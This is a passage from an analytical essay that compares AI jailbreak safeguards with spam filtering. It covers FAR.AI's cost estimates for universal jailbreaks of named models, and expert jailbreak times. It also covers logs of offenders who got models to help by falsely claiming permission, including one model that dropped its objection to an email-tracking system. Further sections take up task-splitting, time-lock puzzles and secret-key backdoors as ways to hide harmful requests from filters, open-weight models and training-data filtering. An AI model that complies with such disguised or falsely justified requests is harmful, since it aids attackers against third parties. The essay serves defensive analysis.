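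Grok and Gemini were therefore much better protected in biology than elsewhere, which suggests that their developers could have done better in the other domains. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four domains. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, discussed the reasons in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Developers started with biology, and a new safeguard takes about a year to get ready for public use. Harmful requests are also harder to separate from harmless ones in chemistry. International treaties already name the chemical weapons, so the sensitive information is how to make them, and that overlaps with what ordinary industry uses.

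### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first one in each domain:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × overlap

A candidate is one combination of techniques. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Confirming that a remaining candidate works on three-quarters of requests takes 103 attempts in total. The overlap is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different, and higher if many are versions of the same idea, because similar jailbreaks give the attacker fewer separate chances of success.

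Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the short test, and one in 50 is a universal jailbreak. The attacker makes 8 attempts with every candidate and 95 more with each one that passes, for an average of 17.5 per candidate. Finding a jailbreak then costs about $44, if the two sets of attempts don't overlap. An attacker who skipped the short test and made all 103 attempts with every candidate would spend about $258.

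| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of a successful attack, used when every attack tested failed. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in every 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed. An attacker should then expect to try more than 300 candidates before one succeeds. Testing twice as many attacks would have roughly doubled the limit if they had all failed too. The limit therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how far above it the real cost of breaking either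 model is.

The test shows only that a random search would probably take a long time to find a jailbreak, not that none exists. FAR.AI's techniques can make more than 100 million combinations, and if three in every 1,000 worked, there would be more than 300,000 jailbreaks.

### What the estimate leaves out

FAR.AI counted only what the model's developer would charge for the attempts. It assumed the attacker already had the tools, so someone starting from nothing would also have to build them or pay someone else to. But someone who knows which techniques work needs fewer attempts. The expert's choices succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini.

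Timm and colleagues also fixed the attacks in advance, leaving out methods that change an attack in response to the model's answers, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Bayoumi and colleagues had found a large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on their own defence, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be much easier for a persistent attacker to break than their zeros suggest. FAR.AI calls the test a minimum standard for this reason. The test also covered only conversations, without giving the models tools to carry out tasks.

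An automatic grader labeled each attack as a success or failure. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at the same rate everywhere, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% on average, just too low to count as universal. The true number of jailbreaks was therefore probably higher.

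The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When the researchers varied the length and strictness of the short test, Grok's median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. Grok was still the cheapest to jailbreak at every setting, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the most expensive.

All four companies' models keep changing, and newer results use a different measure. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards. For requests for help with chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 would have a 69% chance of at least one success against the first model and 25% against the second. But one success isn't a universal jailbreak, so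 we can't convert these rates into dollar figures like FAR.AI's.

Neither measure shows how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in the same month the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft scale.

### Measuring in hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares how long the Institute's experts took to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The older model took them about 10 minutes and the newer one just over seven hours, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The team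 still broke every model it tested.

The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the team broke the first with a public attack it already knew. Part of the increase therefore reflects the difference between using an old attack and finding a new one. A developer could produce a similar increase just by blocking well-known attacks, though Davies attributes the improvement more broadly to companies' investment in classifiers and special training.

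Jailbreaking times also varied a lot between subjects and companies. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, so developers can't expect greater capability alone to make their models secure. In a competition the Institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability explained about a tenth of the differences in resistance.

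If an expert charges $200 an hour, the cost of the time needed to break Davies's two models rises from about $33 for one to $1,400 for the other. Both are well below FAR.AI's $14,200 limit, although Davies's models were older. An expert who can adapt an attack may find a jailbreak for less than a random search would cost, so the limit applies only to attackers who search as FAR.AI did.

By mid-2026, Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's best safeguards. Two 40-hour weeks would cost $16,000 at the same rate. But the Institute's first, limited jailbreak of Fable 5 took hours. The time depends heavily on how much the jailbreak has to do, so published times are comparable only when they are based on the same definition of success.

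Davies expects attackers to keep developing better methods and thinks defenders are a long way from solving the problem. Gleave, who believed for most of a decade that attackers had the advantage, now thinks defenders can have it when someone wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. In that case, the attacker has to get thousands of words of help from the model without triggering any monitor. Both could be right, since safeguards can become much harder to defeat without becoming impossible to defeat.

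### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answer

A disguise may make a jailbroken model's answer worse, just as Graham hoped that disguising spam would weaken its sales pitch. FAR.AI's experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because the grader checked that answers were detailed and relevant but not that they were correct. The researchers made the grader's checklists from another AI model's answers, so an answer could pass by repeating that model's mistakes.

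Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss using advanced science questions with known answers. Two of the attacks they studied lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. If a project needed ten correct answers in a row, each as hard to get as a test answer, the chance of success would fall from about 5% to 0.08% under the first attack and 0.001% under the second. Either jailbreak would be almost useless for a long project unless the attacker could recognise and correct the mistakes.

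Gleave described two more studies to The Cognitive Revolution. Researchers at ETH Zurich, including Kristina Nikolić and Florian Tramèr, found that jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics questions reduced its accuracy by up to 92%. But in 2026 Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that jailbreaking newer leading models barely reduced their accuracy.

The kind of attack probably explains part of the difference. The attacks on Claude Opus 4 had to get past separate classifiers for the request and the answer, so the model had to deal with a disguise as well as the science question. An attack that only persuades the model not to refuse can leave the question in plain words. According to Gleave, many of the most effective techniques work this way and resemble fooling a gullible person.

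The models have also improved. A more capable model may be able to handle a disguised request and still answer well, as a fluent speaker of a foreign language can do arithmetic in it more easily than a beginner. Timm and colleagues say that the loss in answer quality disappears as models become more capable, and that developers can't rely on it for safety.

People could barely read the image spam fonts that defeated OCR software, and they weren't going to get much better at it. This limited how far spammers could disguise their text. Jailbreaks may not have the same limit, because AI models get better at understanding disguised text. A strong filter may still force attackers to use disguises that make the model's answers worse, but developers would have to measure this again for each new model.

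### What real offenders did

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes actual misuse recorded in AI logs that offenders had left exposed online. It reports that most offenders simply claimed to have permission for what they were doing, and the models usually complied. Cisco Talos saw no sophisticated disguises. The report was published in August 2026, within days of FAR.AI's comparison.

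The two results are consistent because FAR.AI chose requests that almost nobody could have a legitimate reason to make, whereas many of the offenders wanted help with programming or finding software flaws. An authorized security tester may make exactly the same request as an intruder. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026) that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

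A model may interpret a request correctly and still be unable to detect whether the user is lying. Laboratory tests of disguised requests can't measure this weakness. A better text classifier won't help much if an honest user and a liar write the same words, but checking who controls an account or a computer network might.

The logs came from people who exposed them by mistake, so they probably overrepresent careless offenders. More careful offenders might use harder methods that leave no trace. But the careless ones had little reason to learn sophisticated jailbreaks if a simple lie was enough. Cisco Talos also didn't report what share of harmful requests the models refused, so we can't estimate a success rate.

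Not everyone who got past the safeguards became an effective attacker. Novices could produce working tools but had trouble improving them, while experts used the models to find previously unknown software flaws. In one case, a model gave an operator the basic program for a tool to overload websites with traffic before it began refusing requests, so the refusal only made further work on the tool harder.

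Another log came from a bulk mailer who used an AI model to build a system for testing tens of millions of old email addresses. The system sent each address a privacy notice containing a tracking image, much as spammers had done twenty years earlier. The model objected that the recipients hadn't signed up, then withdrew the objection when the operator claimed they were former users of the service. Gmail began limiting how many of the messages it would accept because they kept failing DKIM, regardless of whether the operator's claim was true. A more competent operator could have fixed the signatures, but Gmail could then have tracked complaints against the authenticated domain.

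### Trying another model

Attackers can also avoid a strong safeguard by choosing a model with a weaker one. Cisco Talos watched one person abandon a model that refused and finish the job with an uncensored version. FAR.AI argues that the public's protection therefore depends on the weakest leading model an attacker can reach.

By its estimates, the cheapest way to get help with chemical weapons from any of the four models was to spend about $102 attacking Grok. If Grok's developer matched Fable 5's safeguards, the lowest cost would rise only to $307, because the attacker could use Gemini instead. The cost would rise above $14,200 only if Google improved its safeguards too. Further spending on safeguards by Anthropic or OpenAI would not change the lowest cost while Grok's and Gemini's safeguards stayed the same.

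This assumes that every model is capable enough for the job. If only Fable 5 can find a particular software flaw, jailbreaking Grok doesn't help, and the attacker has to defeat Anthropic's safeguard. As less capable models improve, including those that anyone can download, the model with the weakest safeguard is more likely to be able to do what the attacker wants.

Spammers couldn't switch providers in this way. To reach Gmail's users, they had to get past Gmail's filter, even if another provider's was much worse. Gmail's users benefited directly when Google improved that filter, and a provider with a bad filter heard complaints from its own customers. The victims of AI misuse may have no connection to the company whose model the attacker used, so that company has less commercial reason to protect them.

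Companies also disagree about which jailbreaks are urgent. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer, the company said it had no plans to fix it, while another developer treated a similar finding as a top priority. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on defences that some leading companies already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services. The standard would do most to stop attackers from switching to weaker models if it covered every capable model, since even one exempt model could leave them an option as easy to jailbreak as before.

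Stronger safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and its biology safeguard passed the question to a weaker model. A company can perhaps tolerate such mistakes in biology, but wide safety margins are harder to accept in programming, which brings in much of the revenue.

### When a price deters

As with spam, the cost of a jailbreak deters people who expect to gain less than they would spend. A swindler who hopes to make $5,000 might give up if a jailbreak cost $14,200, but a gang expecting a $1 million ransom would not. A cost of $58 or even $300 would deter very few people with a serious plan. For someone who wants to kill people, even $14,200 may be a small part of the attack's total cost.

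Spammers had to keep paying because Google kept closing their accounts. A jailbreak can keep working until the developer notices and fixes it, and its finder can share it. Gleave compares the most valuable ones to undisclosed software flaws, which attackers can sell or save for later. A $14,200 jailbreak costs $14.20 per user if 1,000 people use it, but $1,420 per user if the developer fixes it after ten people have used it. A quick fix can therefore make a jailbreak much more expensive per user, even if it is no harder to find.

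The person using the model may also not be the one paying for it. Axios reported that some of the offenders Cisco studied appeared to be using accounts and access keys stolen from companies. The developer's charges did not deter them, just as proof of work did not deter spammers who used hijacked computers.

For an attacker with enough money, the number of attempts may matter more than their price. Suppose one model's safeguard fails after 200 attempts and another's after 3,000, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading a reviewer to investigate. The chance of an investigation is about 18% for the first model and 95% for the second. A stronger safeguard would therefore give the company more time to catch even a well-funded attacker.

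That depends on the company acting on what it finds. Gleave thinks account bans are currently weak because people can buy access from resellers. He pointed out that many people in China use Claude although Anthropic doesn't allow accounts there. He would rather require a minimum deposit for each account than an identity check. If the company bans an account after 50 suspicious attempts and keeps its $50 deposit, the attacker in this example would lose about $200 on the weaker model and $3,000 on the stronger one. An honest customer could spend the deposit on ordinary use, but could lose both the deposit and the account if banned by mistake. Someone using stolen accounts would still pay nothing.

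## Where the comparison with spam breaks down

Bans and deposits deter an attacker only if the attack takes many attempts, and spam always does. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of spam, so 1,000 of every million messages arrive. At Graham's rate of 15 sales per million recipients, a spammer would need to send about 67 million messages to make one sale. That would cost almost $5,900 at $88 per million messages, and about $330 even for a botnet owner who pays $5 per million. A margin of $20 per sale would not cover either cost.

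An AI safeguard that stops 99.9% of harmful requests gives much less protection than a spam filter that stops 99.9% of spam, because a single useful answer may be enough for serious misuse.

### One answer may be enough

If each attempt has a chance p of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000.

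Banning the attacker's account helps a great deal at first. If each failed attempt carries a chance b of a permanent ban, the chance that an account gets an answer before the company closes it is

p / [p + (1 − p) × b]

With b at 5%, this is about 2%, and an account lasts about 20 attempts on average. But the attacker can open another account. The table uses two prices: the roughly ten cents Hearn reported for a Gmail account, and a $50 deposit of the kind Gleave suggested.

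| Accounts used | Chance of at least one success | Cost at 10 cents each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $0.10 | $50 |
| 10 | 18% | $1 | $500 |
| 35 | 50% | $3.50 | $1,750 |
| 50 | 63% | $5 | $2,500 |
| 150 | 95% | $15 | $7,500 |

The bans only make the attacker pay for a new account after every 20 attempts or so. The attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. They also assume that the company can't connect a new account to a banned one, that the safeguard stays the same, and that the attacker can recognise a correct answer. An attacker who learns from refusals would do better than the table shows, and so would a company that retrains its classifier on the failed attempts or notices that 50 accounts share a payment card.

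Most serious misuse requires more than one answer from an AI model. Sharma and colleagues say that a novice making a weapon would need detailed help with most of the steps and usually couldn't check whether that help was correct. If an attacker needed ten answers, and each attempt to get one had a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would need about 10,000 attempts and would lose about 500 accounts, or $25,000 in deposits.

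However, an attacker with a universal jailbreak would only have to search once and could then use it for every question. The reply also doesn't cover an expert who is stuck on one step, so the table applies unchanged to that person.

Williams-King and colleagues argue that when failure would be catastrophic, engineers should use formal methods, which give mathematical guarantees about how a system behaves. Their example is NASA, which spends about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines. At the error rate they cite, that program has about four bugs, while ordinary professional code of the same length would have 6,000 to 20,000. But nobody has defined a harmful answer as exactly as NASA can specify what its software should do.

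### Ten harmful requests in a million

Spam once made up most email, so a spam filter was usually right when it blocked a message. If 600 of 1,000 messages are spam and a filter blocks 576 of those along with 4 good messages, fewer than 1% of the blocked messages are good.

Gravely harmful requests to a chatbot are rare. Suppose a company handles a million exchanges, ten of them gravely harmful. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's final system, would flag 500 exchanges. Even if it caught all ten harmful ones, 490 of its flags, or 98%, would be false, and the share would be higher if it missed any. If a classifier flagged only a tenth as much traffic and still caught all ten, 80% of its flags would be false.

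The number ten is a guess, and a broader definition of harm would raise it. AI Village points out that the guardrails people bypass mostly enforce a company's terms of service, and breaches of those terms are surely more common than attempts to build weapons. Even so, it says very few users try to bypass the guardrails.

The harm from 490 false flags depends on what the company does with them. If it only refuses the request, it annoys about one user in 2,000. If it bans the account or calls the police, nearly everyone it acts against is innocent. Email providers rarely faced this problem with botnets, because they could block home IP addresses in advance.

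A company can be more confident that a flagged user is an attacker if it waits for repeated flags. Suppose false flags fall at random on 0.05% of harmless exchanges. A user who has 100 harmless exchanges then has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being flagged three or more times. An attacker searching for a jailbreak might be flagged that many times in an afternoon.

Mistaken flags, though, are concentrated among people who study viruses or toxic chemicals. So repeated flags distinguish attackers from most users fairly well, but not from people in these fields, who resemble attackers most. Vetting these users would help more than flagging them again.

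### Nobody complains about a successful jailbreak

The recipient of a spam message doesn't want it and can report it. Gmail also learned from messages that recipients left unmarked. Hearn explains that Gmail counted these messages as good, and that most of its "not spam" reports were implicit in this way.

Someone who jailbreaks a model wants the output, so they have no reason to report it. If an AI company treated unreported outputs as harmless, it would mislabel every successful jailbreak, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to let more of them through.

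Without complaints, a company has trouble even counting its failures. An email provider can estimate how much spam it missed by reading a sample of delivered mail. In the mailbox above, the inbox holds 396 good messages and 24 spams, so anyone who reads 100 messages will probably find five or six spams. Suppose the AI classifier misses two of its ten harmful exchanges. Those two are mixed in with almost a million harmless ones, so reviewers would find about one for every 500,000 exchanges they read. No company could measure its miss rate this way, and reading that many exchanges would also harm its users' privacy.

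A company may never find out which real conversations were attacks, so companies measure misses mostly on attacks that they commissioned or wrote themselves. AI Village's competition also lets defenders check their results against known attacks. The organisers supply the harmless conversations and rival teams supply the attacks, so the organisers can tell a defender afterwards which was which, although the defender can't tell during the contest.

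Other sources partly replace the missing reports. Bounty programmes pay people to report jailbreaks, and customers whose API keys have been stolen will query the bill. Fraud victims complain to their banks, and investigators who find a criminal's chat logs can pass them to the company. But these reports arrive late and cover some harms much better than others. A company may not learn that its model helped someone make a weapon until after the weapon has been used.

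### Honest and hostile requests in the same words

Gmail could let its users define spam because each recipient knew whether a message was welcome. A question to an AI model about how a virus spreads between animals may come from a vet, a student or someone planning an attack. They differ in purpose, and the text may contain no sign of it.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that filtering has limits even when the filter's owner knows exactly what to forbid. It distinguishes filters that look for particular words from filters that judge meaning. It focuses mainly on the second kind and gives three arguments.

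Some requests and answers contain programs, and no filter can decide for every possible program whether it is malicious. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), under which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. They cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

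Their next argument does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose a filter allows some answers and forbids others. Someone can always make up a code in which an allowed answer stands for a forbidden one, so any allowed answer might be a forbidden one in disguise. If the filter has to block disguised versions too, it must block every answer once it forbids any, so it can only allow everything or nothing.

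This proof assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes and that the user may have a code that the filter lacks. It also covers only filters that check the answer by itself. Anthropic's exchange classifier also reads the request, which may include the user's explanation of the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict proof doesn't cover filters of this kind, though the difficulty with programs returns if the explanation is itself a program.

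The third argument is that a harmful task can be split into harmless parts. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, consists of functions that each have legitimate uses. Someone could request these functions in separate conversations and then combine them. A filter that examines one conversation at a time would have no harmful request to block, whether it judges words or meaning.

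In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different answers still lets through one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, per request. A page of 3,000 characters takes about 24,000 bits, so extracting it would take about 24,000 requests. At 100 requests a day, one account would need 240 days, and its activity would look very unusual. In this case, an ordinary usage limit would nearly close the theoretical loophole.

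Splitting a task into a few useful parts takes far fewer requests, but the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues see this as the main practical limit on the attack. A model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but that only helps someone who already knows what to spell. Splitting therefore works better for experts than for novices, and better for programming than for laboratory work that depends on unfamiliar steps.

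Some researchers conclude that developers should treat safeguarding AI content as a computer security problem rather than try to build a better classifier. Developers could monitor users over time and control which people and programs can reach which tools and data. A service with a narrow purpose could also allow only requests and answers from an approved list, which would give much firmer guarantees but remove most of what makes a chatbot useful.

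### Puzzles that a filter has no time to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using cryptography. It starts from the fact that a filter normally does much less computation than the model it protects. If the filter did as much, the developer might as well use it as the model.

Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. The standard puzzle asks for the remainder when

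r^(2ᵗ)

is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known way is to start with r and square it t times in a row, keeping the remainder each time. If n is 77, r is 2 and t is 10, ten squarings give 16. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can work with 6 × 10, or 60, instead. Since 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is just 2⁴, which is also 16. With very large numbers, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

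Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguise the result as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

Dwork and Naor's defence against spam made the sender do a slow calculation. Ball and colleagues' construction reverses this, so the defender has to do a slow calculation while the attacker does a quick one.

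The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that there are many different innocent prompts to imitate. Its main limitation is that the proof builds a special model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds inside. Such a model could exist, but the proof doesn't show that any commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues admit that the model is contrived but warn that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. In 2016 a thief stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity.

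In another version, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and even a filter with far more computing time can't detect the request. This is somewhat plausible even though a developer wouldn't knowingly train a model to cooperate with attackers, because a backdoor planted through poisoned training data also depends on a secret phrase that the attacker knows and the developer doesn't.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on checking answers when the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in a long business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain kinds of customer. The limit matters less for a plain poison recipe, which a knowledgeable reader can recognise.

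Both papers examine whether a filter can catch everything, which no spam filter ever had to do. A proof that some messages will always get through would not have been a serious problem for Gmail, which could let a few through every day without losing its users. The same proof is more serious for a safeguard against weapons, although it doesn't estimate how hard the successful requests are to find.

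Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the model's internals can't ensure safety on their own. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues added to Anthropic's classifiers has that access, so it may detect a hidden request once the model has solved the puzzle. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will recognise every harmful request, and Glukhov and colleagues doubted that anyone could guarantee this.

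### Models that anyone can download

An AI company that runs its own model has more control over its users than any email provider had over the people sending it mail. It gives up this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the company's filters, and the company can't recall the copies.

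In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far such open-weight models were behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The open models' built-in refusals barely interfered with the tests.

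*Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes several similar estimates. The May 2026 estimate compares general ability since January, and Epoch AI likens the difference to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Published | Measured by | Ability | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
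| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its own tests the gap had narrowed. The October figure comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in cybersecurity at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

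A model that is months behind can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

In cybersecurity, a safeguard on a closed model mainly delays attackers. Once an open model can do the same work, an attacker no longer needs a jailbreak. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Five months of warning is much more useful to an organisation that can update its software in a week than to one that takes a year.

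Open models also benefit their users, who can keep data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) quotes both sides of the argument over releasing them. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in. He says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that, unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week. The article adds that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

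### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Anyone who has an open model's weights can retrain it to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which a few hundred steps of further training restored a suppressed ability at negligible cost. Researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place.

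In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep documents that merely looked suspicious. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

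Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which one subject had been filtered out, then tried to teach them that subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could resist. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

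The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation. A safeguard added after training prevented this, but no version withstood both supplied documents and further training. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps aren't many for an attacker who already has the equipment. They think good training text may be the real obstacle, because the harmless substitute they used came from a project that cost over $200,000.

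Later work suggests that the obstacle can be higher. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power, and the method worked better as the models grew. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training steps that pushed a model away from medical text. To match an unfiltered model on that text, their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining data as one that had only been filtered.

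These models are small by commercial standards, and medical knowledge is only a stand-in for weapons knowledge. The method also protects nobody unless the developers of the leading open models adopt it. It removes knowledge that honest researchers need, although a company that hosts its own model can work around this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a separate database that the model can consult. The study of protein models describes confining the dangerous knowledge to a few parameters, which the developer can delete from the public model and keep in the version for vetted users.

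### Which AI harms resemble spam

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering training data seems to work for some harms and not others. It can remove precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents. It has been much less successful against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, and models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. They only conjecture that the difference between precise knowledge and general tendencies explains these results, but the distinction is useful for sorting harms.

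| Misuse | How much output it takes | Who may notice | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk fraud | Thousands of messages | Recipients, banks and email providers | Fluent text |
| Fake accounts and reviews | Hundreds or thousands | The websites that host them | Fluent text |
| Propaganda | Usually many posts | Websites and researchers, but few readers | Fluent text |
| Breaking into a network | One success, after many steps | The victim, often afterwards | Skills that overlap with ordinary programming |
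| Help with a weapon | A few dozen good answers, or just one | Perhaps nobody before an attack | Specialised knowledge |

Bulk fraud closely resembles spam and often is spam. A fraudster needs to reach many people, so a safeguard that stops most attempts cuts the income. Messages that get past the AI company's safeguards still have to get past an email provider or a bank. Removing knowledge from the model would achieve little, since writing a convincing message about a missed delivery takes no secret information. The comparison with spam fits less well when a fraudster carefully chooses one victim, because a single success may pay for the whole effort.

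Fake accounts also resemble spam, and the website that hosts them can raise their price, as Google did. Propaganda needs volume too, but user reports are less useful for detecting it. People complain about a fake shop that takes their money, while a reader who agrees with a fake post has no reason to complain. Investigators therefore have to rely more on signs that the accounts are connected.

Help with weapons differs from spam because a few answers can be enough to do harm, requests for it are very rare, and no recipient reports it. Leaving knowledge out of the model also looks most promising for weapons, because the knowledge is specialised and most users would never miss it.

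Network break-ins are the hardest case to compare with spam. As with spam, victims can report them, and an attacker who uses a hosted model has to keep coming back, which gives the company time to act. But the requests look like honest security work, and a developer can't remove the underlying knowledge without making the model worse at programming. This is also the field where open models have come within months of closed ones, so an attacker banned by a company may be able to switch to an open model.
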